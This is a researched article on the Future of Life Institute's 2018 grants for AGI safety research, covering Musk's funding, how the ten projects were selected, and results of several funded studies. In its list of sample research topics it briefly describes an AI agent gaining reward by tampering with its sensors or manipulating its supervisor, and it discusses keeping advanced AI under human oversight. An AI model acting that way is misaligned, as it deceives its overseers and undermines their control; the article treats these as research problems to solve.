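# The Future of Life Institute's 2018 Grants for AGI Safety Research

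## Where did the money come from, and what came before and after?

On 25 July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, announced ten grants for research on making artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, supplied the money. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the grants, which range from $78,289 to $276,000 and total $2,000,036.

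People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), the call for proposals for this round, defines it as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, or can learn to. The AI of 2018 was far from that. Conn pointed out that a program that could search the internet could not use that skill to learn Go. Max Tegmark, the physicist who is FLI's president, explained the choice of topic in FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). He wrote that FLI's first round of grants had helped make AI safety a mainstream subject, and that FLI was now turning to the part that remained most controversial and that he thought mattered most.

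### Musk's pledge and the first round

FLI was very small when Musk promised it money. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Life Institute* lists its founders as Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, and its founding year as 2014. It took in $201,329 that year, according to tax filing data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Musk's pledge in January 2015 was about fifty times that amount.

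The pledge came out of a three-day conference on the future of AI that FLI held for 79 participants in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the whole event, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Musk took part, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which helped organise the conference. An open letter after the conference called for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed the letter, and Musk said he committed $10 million because they agreed with it.

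Accounts from that month differ on whether Musk had already paid. FLI's press release, preserved in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), says Musk decided to donate, while CSER wrote that he had provided the money. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, used both "donate" and "pledge". "Pledge" is safer because the money for the first round had a ceiling and a timetable.

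FLI could spend up to $6 million, split evenly over three years at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that followed the competition closely, saw a problem with funding short projects under this schedule. A one-year project would draw only on the first year's $2 million, so if FLI funded any, it could not allocate all of the money for later years.

Open Philanthropy's staff also read the first-round applications, with help from Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers and now head of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May 2015 they told FLI to expect at least $1 million from them. In late June they sat in on the review panel's meeting and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. The extra money let FLI take on shorter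 projects, and many applicants agreed to stretch their projects over more years so that Musk's money could pay for them.

FLI named the winners on 1 July 2015. It chose 37 from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million in total, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford to set up a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for research on AI policy. The second largest, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on aligning AI with human values. The median grant was around $125,000, and the smallest was $20,000. Thirty-two of the 37 grants funded research projects, and four paid for conferences or education.

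### How the grants reached the researchers

FLI chose the projects, but another charity was to pay the grants. The money was held in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In such a fund, a donor gives money to a host foundation, which then owns it, and an adviser recommends where it should go. Under the 2018 call, FLI would collect applications, have experts review them, and advise the fund on which grants to make. The fund would check the recipients and pay their institutions, with the first payments due on 1 September 2018. FLI and the fund would then monitor the work together through the researchers' reports.

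This is why FLI's lists give an "amount recommended" for each project, which could differ from what the team finally received. FLI described its 2015 payments as first instalments on projects that would get money for another year or two "if successful".

The arrangement also makes the accounts harder to interpret. For 2016, 2017 and 2018, the total expenses in FLI's tax filings are within about $0.1 million of the totals in its annual reports, and research grants made up most of those totals. FLI therefore seems to have recorded the grants as its own spending, whichever body sent the payments. For 2015, however, FLI reported spending $2.9 million in its annual report but only $1.7 million in its tax filing, so some of the first instalments may have bypassed its books.

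### Where the rest of the $10 million went

Conn described both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million. How much of it they used depends on the cost of the first round, for which FLI has published different figures. The announcement gave about $7 million and the 2015 annual report gave $7.1 million, but the individual grants listed in that report add up to $6.7 million. FLI's current programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. FLI does not explain the differences, though projects that ended early or received less than planned could account for the lowest figure.

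| Total used for the 2015 round | Musk's share, without Open Philanthropy's $1.186M | Musk's share plus the $2.0M of 2018 | Left of the $10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.1M (annual report) | $5.9M | $7.9M | $2.1M |
| $7.0M (announcement) | $5.8M | $7.8M | $2.2M |
| $6.7M (sum of listed grants) | $5.5M | $7.5M | $2.5M |
| $6.5M (programme page) | $5.3M | $7.3M | $2.7M |

In 2015, FLI said it would put the remaining $4 million into whichever areas came to look most promising. The 2018 round used half of that. Whichever figures are used, at least $2 million of the pledge is not linked to any grant.

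FLI's annual reports show no sign of a third set of grants from Musk's money. AI research made up 89% of FLI's spending in 2015. The share was 84% of $2.6 million in 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), and 61% of $2 million in 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* puts it at 75% of $3 million in 2018, most of it for the ten new teams. AI research spending over the four years was about $8.2 million, slightly less than the $8.7 million total of the grants listed for the two rounds.

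The two years after that also leave little room for the missing sum. According to ProPublica's data, FLI's total expenses were $1.28 million in 2019 and $0.47 million in 2020, which is less than $2 million even if all of it was Musk's money. He could still have paid FLI money that it did not spend at once, since it took in $1.1 million more than it spent in 2019. The data do not name donors, so this is only a possibility.

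The Musk Foundation's filings do not settle where the money came from. *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002* (Coren, 2020) reviews nearly two decades of them. The foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015, or about $7 million in total, so it cannot have paid out $10 million for AI research by then. Its assets had dropped to $57,000 in 2015. Its later giving went mostly to three recipients, two of them donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Coren called such funds "black boxes" because donors can use them to make grants anonymously.

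The Musk Foundation sent FLI $4 million in 2021, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022). The amount matches the "remaining $4M" of the 2015 pledge, but nothing in Fortune's account links the two, and FLI had already counted $2 million of that remainder towards the 2018 round. On its current *Finances* page, FLI says only that Musk provided "seed funding" for its first grant programme. These documents don't account for the last $2 million or so. Musk may never have paid it, or he may have paid it later under another heading.

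### Grants after 2018

By 2020 FLI was a small organisation again, with contributions of $481,825 for the year. Open Philanthropy gave it general-support grants of between $100,000 and $250,000 in each year from 2017 to 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI one of the larger gifts in the history of the field, cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values at $665.8 million. In its tax filing for that year, FLI reported total contributions of $670.5 million. It had never before taken in more than $3.3 million in a year.

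The next grant programme was worth $25 million over several years. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, credited the money to Buterin and the Shiba Inu community, who promote a cryptocurrency token of that name. The programme's stated purpose was much broader than AGI. The Future of Life Institute wanted to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of events that could kill everyone or permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. The scope included nuclear war, engineered pandemics and efforts to improve cooperation between countries. AI still seems to have been the core, since the Future of Life Institute called the programme an "AI Existential Safety Grants Program" in the notes to a podcast about it.

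FLI also changed the form of its support. In 2015 and 2018 it had mainly funded research projects of up to three years. The new programme kept project grants, under the name Shiba Inu Grants, and added Buterin Fellowships, which fund people at the start of their careers. The PhD fellowship was still taking applications in November 2025. It lasts five years and, at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus another $10,000 for research expenses, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*.

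By 2024 a large part of FLI's grant money was going to organisations, many of them outside universities. FLI paid out about $7.5 million in grants that year, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax filings. The biggest recipient was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which had once held the fund for FLI's own grants. It received $2.47 million for projects it sponsored, including the advocacy group Encode and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Federation of American Scientists got $750,000 to study how AI affects global risk. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit that promotes research and tries to shape policy, got $1.5 million to spend as it saw fit. FLI also continued to run open calls, including one on "multistakeholder engagement" that closed in February 2025, according to its *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page.

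In 2025 FLI's grants rose to $26.7 million, about thirteen times the 2018 round. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that a single donor provided 99% of its revenue that year. The Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director, gave $45.2 million, almost all of that revenue. The foundation probably holds some of Buterin's gift, since part of the gift serves as an endowment, but FLI does not say so in the accounts or on its finances page.

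In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) recommended another grant to the same association, of $1.95 million, again as general support. This was nearly as much as the ten teams of 2018 had shared. FLI describes Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. It now refuses donations from companies trying to build AGI, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples.

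## How were the ten projects chosen, and what had changed since 2015?

FLI chose the ten projects in two stages between December 2017 and July 2018. It had run the 2015 round in the same way, and it reused much of the wording of that first call. The main changes were that FLI now funded only work relevant to AGI and no longer offered money for new research centres.

### From the call to the decision

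The Future of Life Institute published the call for proposals on 20 December 2017, and short proposals were due on 25 February 2018. These required only a summary of 200 to 500 words, a draft budget and the lead investigator's CV. Applicants did not need academic credentials, and they did not need a supporting institution until the second stage.

A panel screened the short proposals, and FLI planned to invite the best teams around 23 March to submit full proposals by 20 May. Each full proposal needed 5 to 15 pages on the research, a detailed budget and a list of all other funding the senior researchers had or were seeking. FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each investigator or closely connected group.

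Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence. FLI keeps its reviewers' names secret, but it described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. A panel of scientists was then to rank the proposals, and the ranking decided who won. The panel could also adjust budgets. FLI had promised results by about 31 July and announced them on 25 July.

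Reviewers judged proposals by "expected positive impact per dollar". They considered scientific merit, feasibility and the team's qualifications, among other things, and could support a project that was unlikely to succeed if its possible benefit was large enough. FLI set no maximum request, but it warned that an inflated budget could make a proposal uncompetitive. It also wanted projects that ordinary funders would not support. It thought a good candidate for one of its grants would usually be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation or a company's research budget.

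Teams with multi-year grants had to report on their progress every year, and a committee would then decide whether to renew their funding. FLI expected the committee to end some grants, reduce others and increase a few. All projects had to finish by 31 August 2021.

### Why FLI narrowed the subject to AGI

FLI explained in the call that AI safety had gained many research groups and funders since 2015, but that many of them worked on fairly short-term problems with existing kinds of AI. Few resources went to the problems that AGI would raise. FLI's leaders gave the same reason in its podcast *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017). Tegmark said there was "virtually no funding" for safety research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Krakovna called long-term safety the most neglected area but said that it, too, had been getting more attention. None of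 them gave figures for what other funders were spending.

In its first call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected later competitions to focus on the areas that proved most successful. By 2017 it was instead looking for areas that other funders had neglected.

The change of subject was also smaller than it sounds, because in 2015 FLI had given priority to research that would keep AI safe even if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time. Work on near-term problems qualified for this priority if it was likely to be an important first step. In 2018 FLI made the preference a requirement, so applicants had to deal with AGI directly or explain why their work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards making AGI safe and beneficial.

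To show what it had in mind, FLI published 17 sample topics, the Future of Life Institute's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017). It took many of them from two existing research agendas, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Agent Foundations*. Several were about giving an AI system the right goal:

- **Reward learning.** An AI agent can learn a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from people's demonstrations or feedback. People's time is limited, so how can it learn from less of their input?
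- **Side effects.** An agent may do damage because its designers left something out of its goal. Can researchers measure such damage without listing every possible kind?
- **Goodhart's law.** A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In what ways could this go wrong when a powerful AI system pursues the target?
- **Manipulation.** An agent might get more reward by tampering with its sensors or by manipulating its supervisor. How can it explore its surroundings without falling into this?

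Other topics concerned human control. FLI asked for work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and on corrigibility, which means that a system allows people to correct its goals. It asked whether a corrigible system with only roughly right goals would tend to move towards better ones as people corrected it. FLI also suggested research on how to combine the values of different people. Only one of the 17 topics, how to prevent a race to build powerful AI or make one less dangerous, was mainly about organisations and governments.

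The examples in the 2015 call ranged much more widely. They included legal liability for autonomous systems, autonomous weapons, privacy, the job market and summer schools for students, none of which were on the 2018 list.

FLI said the list was not exclusive, and the winners followed it only loosely. A team led by The Anh Han studied AI races, and Dorsa Sadigh's and Stefano Ermon's teams worked on learning reward functions. No team made side effects, Goodhart's law or corrigibility its main subject.

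### The two calls compared

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Robust and beneficial AI, with priority for advanced AI | Only work relevant to AGI |
| Money on offer | About $6 million | "Millions more", with no exact total |
| Project grants | About $100,000 to $500,000 | About $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Grants for centres | About $500,000 to $1.5 million | None |
| Expected share for computer science | About 50% | About 70%, including related technical fields |
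| Expected share for other fields | About 20% policy, 15% law, ethics and economics, 15% education | About 30% in all |
| Longest project | Three years | Three years |
| Selection | Short proposal, then full proposal by invitation | Short proposal, then full proposal by invitation |
| Cap on overhead | 15% | 15% |
| Time to write a short proposal | About six weeks | Almost ten weeks |
| Full-proposal deadline to results | 45 days | 66 days |

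Overhead is the part of a grant that a university takes for its general running costs.

Leaving out centres made sense for a smaller round, because a grant the size of the Oxford-Cambridge policy centre's would have used three-quarters of the 2018 money.

FLI also added one criterion, which was whether a project would involve new communities, for example through collaborators outside North America and Europe. This had little visible effect on who won. Six of the ten lead investigators were at American universities, three were at British ones and one was in Australia.

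### The ten grants

Conn listed these grants in the announcement:

| Project | Lead investigator | Institution | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance of AI Programme | Allan Dafoe | Yale University | $276,000 |
| The Control Problem for Universal AI: A Formal Investigation | Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | $276,000 |
| Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems | Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford University | $250,000 |
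| Factored Cognition: Amplifying Human Cognition for Safely Scalable AGI | Owain Evans | Oxford University | $225,000 |
| Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race | The Anh Han | Teesside University | $224,747 |
| Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks | José Hernández-Orallo | University of Cambridge | $220,000 |
| Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback as a Framework for Safe Robot Behavior | Peter Stone | University of Texas | $200,000 |
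| Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation | Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | $150,000 |
| Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning | Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | $100,000 |
| Utility Functions: A Guide for Artificial General Intelligence Theorists | James Miller | Smith College | $78,289 |
| **Total** | | | **$2,000,036** |

The 2018 competition was much harder to win than the first one. According to *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2018, 181 teams applied and asked for $47 million. FLI funded 5.5% of the teams and granted about 4% of the money requested. In 2015 it funded 37 of "almost 300" proposals (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*), or a little over 12%.

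A team's odds of winning a grant fell even though far fewer teams applied, partly because FLI had less than a third as much money to give and partly because it made larger grants. The median grant was about $222,000, compared with around $125,000 in 2015. At the 2015 median, the same $2 million would have paid for 16 projects, and almost 9% of the teams would have won.

No grant came close to the $400,000 at the top of the range. The average award was $200,000 and the average request was about $260,000, so the panel either preferred cheaper projects or trimmed budgets. Dafoe and Hutter each received $276,000, which is $240,000 plus 15% overhead. There may have been a common limit, although FLI did not mention one.

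FLI had expected to spend roughly 70% of the money on computer science and related technical fields, and the actual share was very close to that. The three projects in other fields, Dafoe's on governance, Han's on AI races and Miller's on the economics of utility functions, received $579,036, or 29%. Han's project used computer models to study how competitors behave, and if it counts as computer science, the share for other fields drops to 18%. FLI had said that the number and quality of applications would decide the split, so the panel may not have been aiming for 70%.

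In the first round, the policy centre alone received 21% of the roughly $7 million, about what FLI had expected to spend on policy. The four grants for conferences and education came to $448,807, or 6%, while FLI had expected to spend about 15% on education.

It is harder to tell how strictly the panel applied the AGI condition. Five of the ten teams mentioned AGI by name in the technical abstracts published by the Future of Life Institute: Dafoe's, Evans's, Hernández-Orallo's, Hutter's and Miller's. Stone wrote about future agents with "general purpose" autonomy, and Han about "powerful AI systems". Ermon, Sadigh and Tenenbaum, who received a quarter of the money, described work on human behaviour and cooperation that could apply equally well to ordinary robots. They may have explained the connection to AGI in their full proposals. In a statement for the announcement, Sadigh said that models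 of people's preferences could help AGIs work with people safely.

### Open Philanthropy's review of the first round

Open Philanthropy published two accounts of the 2015 round and was fairly frank in both about the round's weaknesses. Neither was an independent evaluation, because Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the round and its adviser Amodei had sat on the review panel. Daniel Dewey, whose judgements shaped the later account, had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy.

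The first account was *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published on the website of GiveWell, a charity evaluator then closely tied to Open Philanthropy. Its staff were pleased with the proposals and the panel's decisions but had heard complaints from applicants. Some did not know which kinds of research were eligible, and others were unsure whether they should negotiate the 15% overhead cap with their universities.

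Pressure to keep budgets small was a more serious problem. On reviewers' advice, FLI told finalists that bids below $100,000, the bottom of the range in its own call, were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing because such a small grant might not be worth the work of a long proposal. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy thought the budget pressure might have contributed to this, and might partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, then one of the most active areas of AI.

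The second account, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), came out when the projects had been running for a year and a half. In it, Dewey judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It was less interested in six projects on policy and strategy. Another eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Open Philanthropy thought they might well have done similar work anyway. Its staff had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

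About eight projects had been "below the bar" for funding until Open Philanthropy added its money. Going by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This supports Open Philanthropy's earlier view that Musk's money alone would not have covered all the good proposals. If the 2018 applications were of similar quality, FLI must have turned down several projects worth funding.

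The low cost of the 2015 projects surprised Open Philanthropy. Many lasted three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost. The 2018 grants were larger, but spread over three years, they still average only about $67,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers would propose projects that nominally addressed a safety problem but in practice continued research they would have done anyway. In 2018, FLI called this "fishing for money" and had a rule against funding such proposals or renewing any it had funded by mistake.

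The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), which gives the deadlines of the first round, states the rule in the same words, so the rule was not a response to the review. FLI edited that page after the first reviews, so the first applicants may not have seen the rule, but it was probably there from the start. If so, Open Philanthropy's concern grew despite it. Such a rule is difficult to enforce because reviewers have to guess what a team would have done without the grant.

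Some of the other changes in 2018 fit the complaints. Applicants had more time, projects had a minimum budget of $50,000, and the list of topics made it clearer what FLI wanted. The two organisations were also in close contact. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000, mainly to run a request for proposals on the risks of advanced AI, which was probably the 2018 competition. But FLI did not attribute any of the changes to the review, and it left some of the problems in place. The overhead rule stayed the same, and grants were still renewed yearly, even though Open Philanthropy had concluded that multi-year grants would make it easier for researchers to plan and hire.

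### Investigators funded in both rounds

Ermon and Evans are the only lead investigators on both lists of winners, and neither simply continued his earlier project. According to the Future of Life Institute's summaries, Ermon proposed in 2015 to develop methods of reasoning under uncertainty with guarantees of accuracy, while Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices even when they procrastinate or act on impulse. GiveWell reported that Open Philanthropy named both of these projects in 2015 as examples of research directions it found promising or useful.

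Paul Christiano, who had also won a grant in 2015, did not lead a project in 2018, but Evans's new project tested an assumption behind Christiano's proposal for keeping advanced AI under human oversight.

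## What did the projects on human preferences, teamwork and oversight do?

Five of the ten teams studied how AI systems could learn from people, work with them or stay under their supervision. Researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper, so readers can tell roughly which publications FLI helped fund. A paper on the same subject that does not credit FLI is only related work, even if a grantee wrote it.

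### Evans: splitting up hard problems

Most ways of training AI need a person who can judge what the system does or show it what to do. That may stop working once the system is more capable than its supervisor. Evans's project summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), presents Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), as a promising alternative. The method works like this:

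1. Train a system to answer simple questions the way a particular person would.
2. Give that person a harder question and several copies of the system. She splits the question into smaller ones, hands them to the copies and combines their answers. This is amplification. The group is slow, but it can do more than she could alone.
3. Train a new system to give the group's answers directly. This is distillation, and it makes the new system fast.
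4. Go back to step 2, with copies of the new system as the helpers.

The person supervises each new system with the previous one's help, so in theory the two together are always more capable than the system she is supervising. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes IDA as a method for tasks that people can't solve directly or write a suitable reward function for.

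All of this depends on step 2, because extra helpers add little if people can't split hard reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Evans set out to test the idea that they can, which is called factored cognition. AI systems in 2018 were too weak to be the helpers, so he planned to use people instead. Each would get a small piece of a problem and know little or nothing about the rest.

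Such experiments can show whether a group of this kind would be capable, but not whether a system trained on its answers would keep the person's goals, as a reader pointed out in a comment on one of them. The reader added that capability matters for safety too, because developers will have a strong reason to use other methods if IDA produces weaker systems. Another reader doubted that people were a safe starting point at all, since most would probably do great damage if they suddenly had enormous power.

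That experiment was a relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each player had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The players started 40 problems between September and November 2018 and solved four.

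The result is only weak evidence against factored cognition. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but many problems got much less. Fifteen of the 40 never had more than five players. The players were also new to this way of working, and Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone. The failures are more informative than the score. One chain of 41 players made good progress but never found a one-line bug, because nobody could understand the whole program in ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans do not credit FLI in their acknowledgements, so the relay counts as related work.

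The second experiment does credit FLI. Ought (2020), a research organisation where Evans also worked, published it as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The task was to judge, without reading a film review, whether a claim about it was true.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotes. A second expert chose quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did. The experimenters collected 2,722 judgements on 49 complete arguments.

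| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges did better with arguments than without them, and they rarely accepted a false claim. But the experimenters chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the data, and separately for each row of the table. With two other settings they reported for the arguments with subclaims, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%. Ought also did not find a clear difference between the last two rows, the comparison that matters most for IDA. The experiment did not show that people can handle harder questions by splitting them further, which is the hope behind IDA.

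Some of the mistakes suggest that short quotes can't always give judges the evidence they need. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes seemed to fit because they called the activists "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older, since one had finished college, but this evidence was spread across the text and did not fit into a short quote. Judges also failed to notice when an argument left something out, which contributed to eight of the nine cases in which they accepted a false claim under one of the settings. Longer arguments and written rebuttals might have helped, but the experimenters had not tried them yet.

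FLI paid for only a small part of this research. Ought thanked "many donors", and Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 in the month the results came out. That is about seven times what FLI had recommended for Evans's whole project. Evans now runs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and mostly studies deception and unexpected behaviour in language models.

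### Sadigh: learning from comparisons

IDA is for tasks that are too hard for people to judge. The other four teams worked on the more ordinary problem that people often know what they want from a machine but cannot write it down as a reward function. The machine then has to work it out from what they choose or do.

Sadigh's team asked people to compare two behaviours, such as two ways for a robot arm to reach for a plate. Comparing is often easier than demonstrating, especially if the robot has many joints. To learn from the answers, the robot needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is:

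P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the reward that the person attaches to behaviour A, and P(A over B) is the probability that she picks A over B. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is zero, she picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The rule therefore allows for mistakes, which are more likely when the rewards are close.

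The robot infers the wrong preferences if it assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose that for half of a self-driving car's passengers, the reward for cautious driving is 2 higher than for fast driving, and for the other half it is 2 lower. The first group picks cautious driving 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time, so together they pick it exactly half the time. A model with one shared reward function can only fit these choices with a reward difference of zero, so it treats the passengers as indifferent even though all of them have a clear preference.

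Sadigh proposed learning a mixture of reward functions instead. Each group has its own reward function and makes up some share of the population. The probability that a random person picks A is the average of the groups' probabilities of picking A, weighted by their shares. The learner has to estimate the shares and the reward functions together.

One answer from each passenger would not be enough in this example, because the mixture and the indifferent population would both split evenly. Two answers from each passenger can distinguish the two populations. If the car asks two questions with the same reward difference, a passenger from either group in the mixture gives matching answers 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), while an indifferent passenger does so 50% of the time.

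People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot also has to choose them well. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), which FLI supported, addresses this problem. The robot describes each behaviour by a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and models the reward as a weighted sum of them. It starts with many possible sets of weights and updates their probabilities after every answer.

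In an established method called volume removal, the robot asks questions whose answers it cannot predict. It may ask whether someone would rather it moved at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and be unable to predict the answer only because the person can hardly tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score under this method, although the answer is worthless.

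They used information gain instead, which is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty the person would have. Suppose the robot thinks that a user's reward difference is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Her answer gives about 0.47 bits of information, where one full bit would tell the robot which value is right. If the two possibilities are +0.1 and −0.1, her answer gives only about 0.002 bits. Volume removal rates these two questions as equally good. The robot can also assign each question a penalty and stop when no remaining question has an information gain greater than its penalty.

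Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on simulated users in four environments, and the information-gain method learned the right weights faster in all of them. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets with a robot, and 12 people for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

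These are good results for a small study, but they cover only part of Sadigh's plan. The robot learned one reward function for one user at a time, so the study did not test mixtures. The study also relied on the choice rule being roughly right. Sadigh had warned in her summary for FLI that a learned reward function often doesn't explain people's behavior well in dangerous situations.

### Ermon: several agents with different goals

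Ermon's project used demonstrations instead of comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This is difficult even with one agent, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. It is harder with several agents, because the best action for each also depends on what the others do.

The closest paper is *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Yu, Song and Ermon. They thanked Toyota, Amazon, Qualcomm and several US government funders but not FLI, so the paper is related work. To allow for imperfect experts, they assumed that each agent chooses its actions by a version of Sadigh's choice rule, given the other agents' actions.

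Their method is a contest between two kinds of neural network. For each agent, one network tries to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while another controls the learner and tries to pass for the expert. In an earlier method of this type, MA-GAIL, the first network ends up giving every action a 50% chance of being the expert's. The learner may then be a good imitator, but the network no longer holds any information about the reward. Yu and colleagues avoided this by building a reward estimate, f, into the formula for that probability:

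D = e^f / (e^f + q)

Here q is the probability that the learner takes the action. When D settles at 50%, f must equal the logarithm of q, so it still differs between actions.

The researchers tested this on three simple simulated games with two or three agents. In one, three agents had to reach three landmarks together. The experts scored −43.2 on average, and agents that moved at random scored −391.3. The new method scored −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL. In a competitive game, the average correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.69, up from 0.45.

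The "experts" were trained AI agents, whereas Ermon had told FLI that he wanted to imitate and explain human behaviour. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) also pointed out that the method needed a lot of data and that nobody had tested it with many agents. Still, numerous later methods build on the method and MA-GAIL, according to *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

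### Tenenbaum and Stone: teamwork without a plan

Tenenbaum's and Stone's teams both studied ad hoc teamwork, in which agents have to cooperate without agreeing beforehand on how to do it. People often do this, for example when two friends cook together and one starts on the salad because the other has picked up the pan.

Tenenbaum wanted to build computer models of this ability. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) did so in *Too many cooks*, using a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. They named FLI as one of their funders. The agents in the kitchen have to chop ingredients, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. They can see each other but cannot communicate.

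In the method, called Bayesian Delegation, each agent keeps a list of the ways the team might have divided the work. With two cooks and two tasks there are four: both cooks do the first task, both do the second, or they take one each, in either of two ways. The agent gives each possibility a starting probability, which is higher if the tasks would take less time, and updates it by watching what everyone does. If another cook walks towards the tomatoes, the possibilities in which that cook is chopping tomatoes become more likely. The calculation again uses a version of the choice rule, so the agent does not expect its partners to be perfect. The agent then picks the most likely division and does its own part.

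Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents on nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Pairs of Bayesian Delegation agents needed 35.3 steps on average, while pairs of "greedy" agents, which ignored what their partners were doing, needed 71.1. Most of this gain came from the agents' starting probabilities rather than from watching the partner. Agents that had the same starting probabilities as Bayesian Delegation but never updated them needed 37.6 steps, while agents that updated but started with all probabilities equal needed 50.4. Updating was more useful in teams of three, where it cut the average from 41.3 steps to 34.5.

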